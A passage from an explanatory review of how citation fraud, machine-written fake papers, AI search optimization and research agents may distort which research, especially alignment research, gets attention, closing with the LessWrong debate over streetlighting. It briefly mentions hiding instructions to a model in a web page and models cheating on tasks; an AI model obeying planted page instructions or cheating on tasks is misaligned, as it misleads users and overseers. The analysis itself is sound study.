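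The team announced the results on 29 May. Two days later, Google removed the invented researcher's documents and the authors' profiles. It restored the profiles some weeks later. An earlier test document, which the announcement had not mentioned, stayed in the index for longer. Google apparently reacted to the announcement and had not detected the fraud itself.

### Citations for sale

A decade later, Ibrahim and colleagues investigated whether researchers could buy citations. They collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles by starting from two of their own and following lists of co-authors. Among these, they found 1,016 authors with at least 200 citations, at least ten publications, and one year in which citations jumped tenfold and made up at least a quarter of the author's total. Of these authors, 114 had received 18 or more citations from a single paper, which is extremely rare.

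The team compared five of the most extreme cases with similar authors. In their peak year, 96% of the five authors' citations were missing from Scopus, a database that selects the journals it covers, compared with 43% for the matched authors. For each of the five authors, the team also examined the ten papers that cited them most often. In 18 of these 50 papers, the references to the author appeared only in the bibliography.

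One suspicious profile led the team to a company selling citations. Posing as an invented expert on fake news, they paid $300 for 50 citations. These appeared within 40 days in five papers, four of them in one special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Other papers in the same journal cited 11 more authors in similar blocks.

The 114 profiles are about one in 15,000 of those collected, but that is not an estimate of how common the practice is, because the sample was not random. Some of the 114 may also be innocent, but the screen would have missed the team's own purchase, which put only ten references in each paper.

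Ibrahim and colleagues also proposed a warning sign, the c²-index. An author has a c²-index of 40 if 40 papers each cite them at least 40 times. Influential scientists can score highly too, so the team multiplied the index by the share of the author's citations that come from those papers. An index of 40 and a share of 10% give an adjusted score of 4. In a database of over 200 million papers, 485 scientists had adjusted scores of 5 or more, and no Nobel laureate scored above 2. Four scientists already involved in public scandals scored above 5, although the team stresses that a high score does not prove misconduct.

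### What Google did

Google took no action against the invented expert's profile. Before the purchase, the profile had 380 citations, all from 20 articles that the team had generated with ChatGPT, and it ranked 36th in the world for research on fake news. One preprint server deleted the articles after two weeks, but the citations from them stayed on Google Scholar.

The study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in February 2025 as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*. Three months later, Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, wrote that Google had still not removed citations that investigators had shown a year earlier to be purchased. Google had removed the citations of Larry, a cat whose citation record had made the news, in less than a week. Richardson also found a seller offering 100 citations for $300 and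 traced many of a past client's citations to two fake journals, one of which contained an article dated 2015 that discussed ChatGPT. PhilPapers, a philosophy index through which the articles had reached Google Scholar, removed both journals within a week of Richardson's post.

### Pressure that breaks no rules

Most attempts to raise a citation count involve no fraud. Researchers have good reason to cite their own earlier work when they build on it. But Smarsly (2026) reports in *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics* that civil engineering professors in Italy cited themselves notably more after the country tied academic accreditation to citations. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) describes a more extreme case. A postdoctoral researcher uploaded ten short documents in two days, and in five of them, all 37 references were to the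 researcher's own work. The researcher's citations had risen from about 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024.

Promotion on social media is also legitimate, and machine-learning researchers do a lot of it. It probably brings some papers extra citations. But people tend to promote papers they think are good, so a promoted paper could be cited more even if the promotion did nothing. To separate the effect of promotion from the effect of quality, someone would have to choose at random which papers to promote.

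Researchers can also choose topics that attract citations. A paper that reports results on a fashionable benchmark gives everyone else who uses the benchmark a reason to cite it. Smarsly argues that evaluation by citations steers researchers away from risky and interdisciplinary work. For alignment, I expect these topic choices to matter more than fraud, because they change which research gets done as well as which papers rank highly. The studies of purchased citations do not test this inference.

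### Machine-written papers in the indexes

Language models have made it much easier to produce documents that cite whatever their makers want. Smarsly tested this with two papers that a colleague drafted using GPT-4.5 and then revised. They contained 125 references to Smarsly's work. Google Scholar indexed both within three weeks of their release and added the citations to Smarsly's total, which had been about 2,550. Smarsly's h-index stayed at 27.

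Unlike those papers, the ones described in Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* had no real author or content. Three software researchers found a reworded copy of their own preprint, credited to six people who did not exist and padded with irrelevant references. They then found 15 such fakes on the preprint server SSRN, all citing the same conference paper. SSRN has since removed them. The two researchers who gained most from the first fake deny any involvement and say they asked for its removal. They may well be telling the truth, because anyone can plant citations to someone else's work, including to make that person look dishonest. If an index punished authors for suspicious citations, their rivals could plant citations to get them punished.

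Other fake papers use the names of well-known researchers. In *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者*, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026) describes a Times Higher Education investigation into obscure journals that publish AI-generated papers under such names, including those of Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, both prominent in AI safety. One victim learned from a Google Scholar alert that a new paper had been published under his name. When he complained, the journal kept the paper and changed the listed author twice. A false name could mislead AI assistants as well as people, since Jinadu and colleagues found that inflated credentials changed about a fifth of models' recommendations, though not consistently in favour of the inflated papers.

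Some false citations are accidental. Language models invent references, and authors paste them in without checking. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers and preprints from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented references. The invented references disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent, so careless use of AI can add to cumulative advantage.

Peer review does not reliably catch invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found invented references in nearly 300. More than 100 of those papers were in the main or secondary proceedings of a single 2025 conference. According to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association ALPSP, one paper in 458 had a fabricated reference in 2025, rising to one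 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

### Writing for AI search

If people find their reading through AI answers, authors have a reason to try to get their work mentioned in them. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named this effort "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*. They reported that rewriting a web page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%, and that adding quotations, statistics and references worked well. They measured visibility mainly by the share of the answer's words devoted to the page.

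In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) instead measured how early the answer cites the page, and got much less encouraging results. They tested rewriting methods on about 16,000 documents, from product descriptions to news. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject brought a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, all for products, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Placing a document first in the text that the model receives helped far more. The table shows how many places a document gained with GPT-4o mini.

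| | Retail products | Web questions | News | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rewriting method | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| First place in the model's input | 2.77 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.54 |

Of the rewriting results here, only the one for retail products is significant. Even the successful methods lost their value as they were applied to more documents, which is unavoidable when documents compete for places in one list.

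The two studies do not contradict each other. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, objects to citing C-SEO Bench as a refutation of the other study, since a page can get more words in an answer without being cited earlier. It also finds that commercial claims go beyond the evidence. Both studies used models that are now old and gave them the documents directly, which skips the search step. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) addresses the missing search step by publishing pages for 80 fictional brands on the open web. C-SEO Bench left out dishonest methods, such as hiding instructions to the model in a page.

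None of these experiments used research papers, but the position effect suggests how citation fraud could affect AI answers. If a search tool ranks by citations, false citations move a paper up the list, so the model reads it earlier. Part of the position effect may just be that models discuss documents in the order they read them. Still, in May 2025, Richardson found Google's AI Overviews citing articles from the two fake journals.

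### What it would take in alignment

None of these investigations looked at alignment research specifically, so its exposure to citation manipulation has to be inferred. Small counts are the easiest to distort. In the earlier example, where relevance had half the weight, the obscure paper would overtake the famous one if false citations raised it just above the 68th percentile for both citations and momentum. In a field where most papers are less than two years old, a few dozen false citations would probably be more than enough.

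However, buying a few dozen citations for one paper is harder than the price lists suggest. A document can cite a given paper only once, so the 50 citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought added just five to each of ten papers. These services mainly inflate authors' totals, so they affect a tool that ranks by authors' records more than one that ranks by each paper's citation count. Five extra citations could still matter among papers that have almost none.

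Citation momentum is particularly easy to manipulate, because a burst of false citations looks like sudden success. *Features and signals in precocious citation impact* notes that authors whose citations rise quickly and unusually early may include some of the best scientists as well as people gaming the system.

Fraud of this kind would do little to entrench the dominant approaches. Fifty extra citations make no difference to a paper that has thousands, so the fraud would mostly push other little-known papers down the rankings. Invented references would help entrench the dominant approaches if they favour prominent scholars in alignment, as they do elsewhere.

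### Votes and expert curation

Forum votes are also vulnerable, because a post may need only a handful of them to stand out. LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with high scores, so a batch of new fake accounts would have little effect, but the same rule gives a few established members a lot of influence over what others see. Early votes could matter most, as false head starts did in Chupilkin's experiment with AI readers.

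Expert curation looks harder to manipulate, because a curator who reads the work can notice when it is nonsense and has a reputation to lose. PhilPapers' quick response to the fake journals supports this, although it had already indexed them. Selective databases can be manipulated too. The company that sold citations to Ibrahim and colleagues claimed that 14 of its 22 journals were in Scopus.

An index limited to approved journals would exclude most fake papers. It would also exclude the forum posts, preprints and laboratory blogs where much of alignment research appears, which is the bigger drawback for the field.

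## Whether AI use narrows the topics scientists study

It is worse for scientists to study fewer topics than to cite fewer papers, because no search tool can find research that was never done. Several teams have looked in large collections of papers for signs that AI use narrows the topics scientists study, but they define "using AI" differently, and most of the AI use they counted did not involve searching the literature.

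### Forty-one million papers

The best-known study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). James Evans, a member of the team, had argued in 2008 that online journals narrowed the range of papers researchers cite. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

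To find the papers that used AI, they trained BERT, a small language model, on titles and abstracts. Its examples of AI papers came from AI journals and conferences, and its counterexamples were a random 1% of the other papers. BERT picked out 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Against the majority verdict of three experts on a test sample, it had an F1 score of 0.875. (F1 combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers that the model flagged, and is 1 when both are perfect.)

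Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and first led a project 1.37 years earlier. The *Nature* text has "times more", which could mean a larger ratio, but Evans's university, the University of Chicago, uses "times as many" in *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

Some of this advantage may come from how the team identified AI users. If one AI paper is enough to qualify, prolific scientists are more likely to qualify. At the overall rate of 0.75%, a scientist with two papers has a 1.5% chance of having at least one AI paper by luck alone, compared with 20% for a scientist with 30 papers. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which partly answers this objection.

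### What shrank by 4.63%

To measure the breadth of topics, the team used SPECTER 2.0, a model that places papers with similar titles and abstracts close together in a space with 768 dimensions. In each discipline, the team drew 1,000 AI papers at random, calculated their average position c, and measured the distance from c to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖p_i − c‖ among the 1,000 papers

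Here p_i is the position of paper i. They did the same with 1,000 papers that did not use AI, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Extent is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper, so a single outlier can inflate it. If four papers lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the centre, the extent is 10, and the first three hardly affect it. But entropy, a second measure that falls as papers bunch together, was also lower for AI papers, so outliers alone don't explain the result.

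A bigger problem is the comparison behind the abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". The figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science with AI to science without it. Papers that share any one method will probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't, and by the same test, electron microscopy might well appear to narrow materials science. Adding AI papers to a literature doesn't remove the other papers, so science as a whole narrows only if AI draws people away from other topics. That is plausible, given how well AI users do, but this comparison can't detect it.

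The other headline figure, a 22% fall in scientists' engagement with one another, measures citations among papers that cite the same earlier paper. If n papers cite it, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and engagement is the share of those pairs in which one paper cites the other. Ten papers form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them would give an engagement of 20%. The share was 22% lower around AI papers than around other papers. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" that gather around a popular result and ignore each other.

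A more innocent explanation is that a technique that works on both tumours and galaxies will attract citations from people who have no reason to cite each other. This is consistent with the team's finding that an AI paper and the papers citing it covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than the equivalent group for a non-AI paper.

### Why search ranking is an unlikely cause

The study covers three eras: conventional machine learning from 1980, deep learning from 2015 and generative AI from 2023. Support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes, and principal component analysis were among the most common methods. The study therefore counts a geologist who classified rock samples with a support vector machine in 2005 as an AI user, but not a biologist who asks a chatbot what to read every morning, unless the title or abstract reveals it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge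 that their method misses AI use that papers do not mention, and that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

They also looked at why AI research clusters on some topics. The amount of AI research on a topic was related to how much data was available, but had almost no relation to the topic's earlier impact or funding priority. This counts against popularity ranking as the explanation. If search tools were steering scientists towards famous work, AI research should have gathered around the topics that already had the most impact. Scientists seem instead to have chosen topics with enough data to train a model. In alignment research, the same tendency would favour problems with large datasets or easy-to-run automatic tests over agent foundations, whatever a search tool recommended.

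Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found similar clustering in a much wider collection of 227 million works, including the social sciences. They had a language model extract the sentences about methods from each abstract and judge whether those methods used AI, so that a paper that merely discussed AI would not count. Research that used AI was concentrated in a few topics closely tied to computer science and standard statistics. They warn that scholars may start choosing topics because AI can be applied to them. They expect using a chatbot for literature search to have a negligible effect on how a field produces knowledge, but they did not test this.

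Whether narrower work is worse is also debatable. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), a post on an economics blog, recommended treating the *Nature* figures as specific to their context and added that the reported contraction need not be bad. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work may help with replication and produce practical solutions sooner. They worry that a field concentrating on the same developments may settle for a fairly good explanation and never find a better one elsewhere.

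### Whole fields before and after ChatGPT

If language models were narrowing research, whole fields should have become less varied after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this with the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They described each paper by how often it used each word or scientific term, then calculated the average Jensen-Shannon distance between pairs of papers from the same year. This distance is 0 when two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 when they have no terms in common.

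Physics and mathematics hardly changed. Health and life sciences appeared to become much less varied after 2022, but most of the drop came from standard passages on licensing, data sharing and authors' roles. The trend became much flatter when the team removed 105 stock phrases.

Computer science, the field closest to most alignment research, did become less varied. The decline was nearly linear and began well before 2022, when researchers could first ask ChatGPT what to read. It may have slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers converging on deep learning and, later, generative AI. Researchers apparently converged on these methods because they worked.

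This is the most direct evidence here on whether a whole field has narrowed, and it is reassuring about language models' effects up to 2025. However, the measure is not very sensitive. Two random papers from a large field have so little in common that the distance between them is always close to 1, and a small area such as alignment could change a great deal without noticeably affecting the average for computer science.

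Published papers also reflect decisions that researchers made a year or more earlier. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examines an earlier stage, applications for funding from two large US agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. It reports that proposals with more signs of language-model involvement more closely resembled work the agencies had recently funded. That could be an early sign of narrowing, or it could mean that language models make proposals sound alike without changing the research in them.

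### What people cite when they write with AI

The studies of topics offer little evidence about how AI affects what scientists read. The strongest evidence on reading, from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), goes against the worry that AI narrows it.

The first test used 246 million visits to the preprint server arXiv. Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, and the team compared readers who arrived from Bing with readers who arrived from Google, before and after the change. The second test tracked individual authors. The team compared the wording of their abstracts with human-written abstracts and with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, and counted an author as an adopter from the first preprint that looked AI-assisted. The team then compared changes in adopters' references with changes in non-adopters'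 references over the same period.

| | Readers from Bing, relative to Google | Authors who adopted AI, relative to non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Opened 26.3% more often | 11.9% more likely to be cited |
| Typical age of works | 0.18 years younger | 0.379 years younger |
| Citations the works already had | Fewer | 2.34% lower |

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI weakened the established canon. At the least, their results make it hard to argue that AI was pushing the average researcher towards famous papers in 2023 and early 2024.

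The changes are small, and the fall in citations may follow from the fall in age. A ten-year-old paper that has gained citations at a steady rate would have 3.8% fewer if it were 0.379 years younger. Age alone could therefore explain the whole 2.34% fall in citations, even if authors are no more willing to cite neglected work.

The results also describe the average reference and don't measure how much different researchers' references overlap. Adopters could all be citing the same few new papers. Chupilkin's AI readers similarly chose overlapping lists that only loosely matched the papers' existing popularity.

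It is uncertain how many of these authors used AI to find papers. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) cites a survey of 816 scientists in which those who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to use it for other research tasks, such as searching for information. AI-assisted writing is thus a reasonable but indirect sign of AI-assisted search. The same paper finds that heavy users of AI writing explore more fields than light users, but the heavy users already had broader interests before 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors with their own past, which controls for a fixed difference between users and non-users but not for one that was already growing. They list self-selection among the study's limitations. The Bing comparison has a similar weakness, because the chatbot may have attracted a different kind of reader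 to Bing.

The team excluded two kinds of data that matter for alignment. To keep the boom in AI research from distorting the results, they removed preprints in machine learning, artificial intelligence, language processing and two related categories, where most alignment preprints would be. They also counted only references they could confirm as real, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), so the data omit invented references, which tend to credit prominent scholars.

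The results look very different from those of Liu and colleagues, who found that six models tended to choose popular and older work when filling in missing citations. The papers the models chose generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers people chose. The gap was much smaller for citations that drew a contrast, but for these the models chose papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose.

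These findings can both be true because Liu and colleagues tested what models choose on their own, mostly from memory, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues observed people who could search elsewhere, reject suggestions, or use the model only to polish their English. A research agent that writes its own literature review is closer to the models Liu and colleagues tested, while a researcher who checks an assistant's suggestions is closer to the people Kusumegi and colleagues observed. Letting models search may not fully remove this difference, since giving GPT-5.1 live access to the web did not make its citations noticeably more critical.

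### Ideas from research agents

Research agents could narrow a field more directly, because they choose what to work on as well as what to read. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power, by combining five language models with five agent frameworks (programs that organise a model's work into steps). In each run, the agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers and had to propose a new research question and a method.

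They compared the ideas with human papers in three main ways:

- **Breadth** is the average distance between two ideas in the same area. A model again turns each idea into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The human comparison used the starting papers themselves.
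- **Distance from the starting papers** is measured in the same way, from each idea to the average position of its five papers. The human comparison used later papers that cited at least one of the five.
- **Frontier coverage** is the share of a field's most common keywords in the following year, the top 10%, that appear anywhere in the ideas. If there were 200 such keywords and the ideas contained 57 of them, coverage would be 28.5%.

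| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Frontier coverage | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas scored lower on all three. Breadth was lower in 11 of the 12 fields, all but mathematics, and distance was lower in all 12. The sizes of the gaps are less certain than their direction, because the supplement's results for individual fields average about 0.03 for breadth and 0.06 for distance, while the overall figures are 0.045 and 0.088.

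Using several models helped a little. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap in breadth. Alemohammad and colleagues likewise found that much of the concentration in the models' citations remained with a mixture of models.

The agents also proposed new methods far more often than new research questions: about 90% of their ideas had a method absent from the five papers, but only 10.5% had a new question. Tang and Yang give no equivalent figure for human papers, most of which probably also address existing questions. Still, this pattern would matter in alignment, where researchers disagree about which problems are important. Agents that start from papers on training with human feedback might propose hundreds of new ways to do that training but seldom ask whether it is the right problem to work on.

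### How much the starting papers explain

The design would produce some of these gaps even if the agents explored as widely as people do. An agent that combines five papers will tend to produce something between them, just as the average of five numbers varies less than the numbers do. The breadth comparison measures these blends against individual papers, which are naturally further apart.

The distance comparison is also uneven. A human paper counts as follow-on work if it cites any one of the five papers, even in passing. A heart disease study that borrows a statistical test from one of them would count, even though it would be far from the other four. The human researchers had also read far more than five abstracts. A fairer test would give human researchers the same five abstracts and ask them for an idea.

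The instructions also affected how far the ideas strayed from the starting papers. All the frameworks prompted the model for novelty, but ResearchAgent also instructed it to keep one of the five papers as "the focal point". Agent Laboratory's prompt called for something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", and its ideas strayed furthest.

| Framework | How it develops an idea | Breadth | Distance |
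|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Answers a single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | Criticises and revises its own idea | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | Plans the problem, method and experiment in turn | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | Two agents discuss it as postdoc and student | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist | Ranks competing ideas in a tournament | 0.563 | 0.328 |

Agent Laboratory nearly matched the human distance of 0.410, yet it had the lowest breadth of the five. Its agents moved away from their starting papers but ended up closer to each other. Telling an agent to be original may therefore do little for a community if every agent has the same idea of what is original. (Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers are a more direct test of convergence in alignment.)

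Tang and Yang argue that literature search moved agents beyond the five papers, because the zero-shot framework, which could not search, stayed closest to them. But their supplement describes a search step only for AI Scientist and Co-Scientist, so search does not seem to explain Agent Laboratory's result. The experiment also did not vary how the search tool ranked papers, so it can't show what effect popularity ranking would have.

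Low frontier coverage also doesn't show narrowing by itself. The frontier consists of whatever will be most common next year, so an agent that pursued neglected questions would score badly. Low coverage suggests narrowing here only because the ideas were bunched together too. A fourth measure, based on citations to the 20 most similar human papers, likewise favors ideas that resemble popular work, and it predicts a real paper's citations only weakly, with a correlation of 0.155.

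### Whether stronger models explore more

About 99% of the runs used four open models of 8 to 35 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the best models. Only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs used GPT-5.4, and all of those started from papers from 2022.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a theory by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. In this theory, AI with limited or moderate capabilities makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel work only when AI becomes capable enough.

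GPT-5.4 showed no sign of having crossed that threshold. Its breadth was 0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers, the largest gap of any model. Its ideas were also closer to their starting papers than any other model's, at 0.289. Unlike the four smaller models' ideas, they lay near human papers that were about as well cited as real follow-on work. GPT-5.4 seems to have chosen more promising topics but a narrower range of them. Hashemi and colleagues found something similar in their music experiment, where the reasoning models' choices were more concentrated than the other models' before any counts were shown.

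## The dispute over which alignment research gets attention

Before AI agents did much of the research, alignment researchers were already arguing about whether their field had become too narrow. In December 2024 John Wentworth, who works mainly on alignment theory, published *The Field of AI Alignment* on LessWrong. The essay opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers similarly work on problems where they can make progress and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. If he is right, researchers and funders narrowed the field with little influence from search tools.

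### How easy problems could crowd out hard ones

Wentworth imagines two new researchers on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has fooled the sensors people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a human judge. He has small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

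This process can change what a whole field works on even if nobody prefers easy problems. As an invented example, suppose 100 newcomers split equally between an easy problem and a hard one. After each grant, 90% of those on the easy problem continue, but only 30% of those on the hard one do. After three grants, about 36 people are still working on the easy problem and one on the hard one. The next newcomers will find plenty of mentors and papers for the easy problem and almost none for the hard one.

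Wentworth sees similar selection inside companies. In his example, a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI also needs a safety strategy, and consults two experts. One thinks racing is incompatible with safety, while the other holds views that can barely be interpreted as allowing it. The company adopts the second, more convenient view and makes it even more favorable to racing.

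Wentworth also thinks people avoid hard problems even without pressure from funders. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI system able to tamper with its sensors could hide its failures, which would remove the feedback she needs to fix them. She sees nowhere to start, turns back to something easier within seconds, and justifies the switch later. Wentworth blames this on recruitment through student clubs. He wants people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, working in a mostly separate community where progress on hard problems would get attention.

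Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones, since selection would favour them whether or not they were. He also assumes that most current work misses the hard problems, and refers readers who doubt this to other posts for evidence. The essay therefore explains how effort could go to the wrong places, but does not show that it has.

### Gao's comparison with language models

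Leo Gao answered that alignment work that looks shallow now might turn out to be real progress, and he drew a comparison to AI capabilities. For years, some specialists in language and vision insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns, so making them bigger brought nobody closer to real understanding. That view became hard to hold as the models improved. Gao added that most work in any field is poor, but a few people usually do good work anyway.

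Wentworth replied that his complaint was about the poor quality of the most widely copied work, not the amount of poor work. He said much of that widely copied work would stop being relevant once researchers solved the rest of the problem. Gao answered that capabilities research had been like that too. Researchers looked down on simply scaling models up because it wasn't novel, and papers that now seem essential, including the one on scaling laws, got little notice at first.

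This history gives some support to both Wentworth's fear and Gao's hope, since attention went to the wrong papers and the field recovered. But it recovered largely because anyone could measure how much better the larger models performed. Nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a technique will keep a far more capable system safe, so a similar correction in alignment could take much longer.

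They also agreed on more than the essay's tone suggests. Gao offered interpretability as an approach that might work out the way scaling did. Wentworth said he did not usually count it among the approaches he was attacking, and that it could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. An older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, calls one branch of interpretability "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". So even by Wentworth's standards, at least one popular approach does not avoid the core problems in favor of easier ones.

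### Theory without feedback

Many experimenters think theorists are more likely to go wrong. One commenter called agent foundations a castle in the clouds, and said the community's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. Early theorists relied on rough analogies with evolution, and sometimes assumed that an agent had unlimited computing power or that its reasoning was strictly separate from the outside world. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks, progress in aligning these systems will probably come the same way.

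A commenter defending theory answered that unlimited computation is a standard idealisation. Machine-learning researchers also use it when they prove that a neural network can approximate any function. The commenter added that theorists had done more than anyone to study agents that are part of the world they reason about.

It is also unclear who should decide which problems are the hard ones. Another commenter pointed out that theorists' lists of core problems all differ. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team, published a 27-point list of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most people's view of the problem must therefore be wrong somewhere, and someone who sticks with a wrong view can spend years on an irrelevant problem. The commenter guessed that this persistence had done as much damage as streetlighting.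 This seems the most serious objection to Wentworth's remedy, because moving people to neglected problems helps only if someone can tell which ones deserve it. Another reader sympathised with the drunk who searches under the streetlight, because he at least has a chance of finding his keys if they are there.

Wentworth's account of recruitment is weaker than his account of selection. A commenter familiar with MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, wrote that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so rounds were undergraduates. About half of the people MATS accepted were working professionals.

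Theory may also have lost support because of how MIRI handled it. A theorist whom MIRI had supported wrote that MIRI promoted agent foundations and then essentially declared defeat, which convinced many people that any similar approach was doomed. The theorist still considered the broad goals of agent foundations essential, and blamed MIRI for engaging too little with earlier research.

### Where the effort goes

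Agent foundations makes up a very small part of the field's output in both Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers and Arb Research's wider review. Companies and funders also seem to favour experiments. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses Anthropic's list of technical research directions and a call for proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy to illustrate experimental alignment research. One commenter guessed that more than half of AI safety talent works at the leading AI companies, which would give those companies' incentives great influence over the field.

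Newcomers' reading may lean the same way. A commenter who had written an alternative syllabus complained that BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, had dropped its module on agent foundations. Three of the five items in one of its short courses were reportedly about training on human or AI feedback. People chose that reading list, so removing citation counts from a search engine would not change it.

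The counts show which topics get attention, but not whether researchers are avoiding the hard parts of the problem, which is Wentworth's complaint. He accepts interpretability, which is largely experimental, and says theorists are not the only people making headway. A smaller share for theory could also partly reflect its success, because work can move from one category to another. Carlsmith notes that ideas about deceptive AI systems and about supervising AI with AI began as theory, then became testable as models grew more capable.

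### How forum votes differ from citations

The dispute took place on LessWrong, which has its own form of popularity ranking. Readers vote posts up or down, and the weighted total is a post's karma. The default list favours posts that are both recent and highly rated. The Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site, keeps a separate total based on its members' votes, and its posts also appear on LessWrong.

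Suppose, for simplicity, that a site ranked posts by karma divided by age in days (LessWrong uses a different formula). Wentworth's essay, which has 328 points, would score 328 at one day old but only about 11 at thirty days, below a day-old post with 12 points. A ranking by total citations doesn't adjust for age, so an old paper stays ahead until a newer one collects more citations.

Reducing the weight of old votes helps new posts compete with old favourites. It also makes early votes more important, because a post that few people notice in its first days may never get another chance on the front page. A reader can vote in a second and can vote against a post, whereas a citation requires someone to write a paper and raises the cited paper's count even if the writer disagrees with it.

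LessWrong's annual review lets users reassess older posts. In the review of posts from 2024, one user gave Wentworth's essay −4 points, calling it unhelpful on balance and guessing that it got so much karma only because it was provocative. Another gave it +4 and found many parts insightful. But popularity can still determine which older posts people find. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, uses karma to order the posts and comments that link to the essay, from 131 points down to 1.

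The essay got two and a half times as much karma as any post on that list, even though it has no visible results and attacks most of the field. This fits poorly with its own argument that attention goes to work with visible results. Forum readers will evidently reward criticism of the dominant approaches, or at least provocation. But voting for work on hard problems is much easier than doing it, so the votes are weak evidence of what people will work on next.

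### Why automation may favour work that is easy to check

AI could shift alignment research towards some topics even if search tools ranked every paper fairly. If developers can tell good work from bad on a task, they can use that judgement to train a model to do the task well. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
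|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on tasks |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Showing that training a model on insecure code makes it misaligned |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Defining what an agent is |

Carlsmith calls research conceptual if it can be neither tested nor proved, regardless of how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it would not fit Carlsmith's category because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks people are much worse at judging work they can't test or prove, such as philosophy and forecasts of the future, so he worries most about automating the parts of alignment that resemble those subjects. Mathematics solves only part of this problem, since a valid proof can rest on a definition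 of agency that misses what matters about real AI systems.

Existing experiments fit this pattern. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that its results cover only tasks that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

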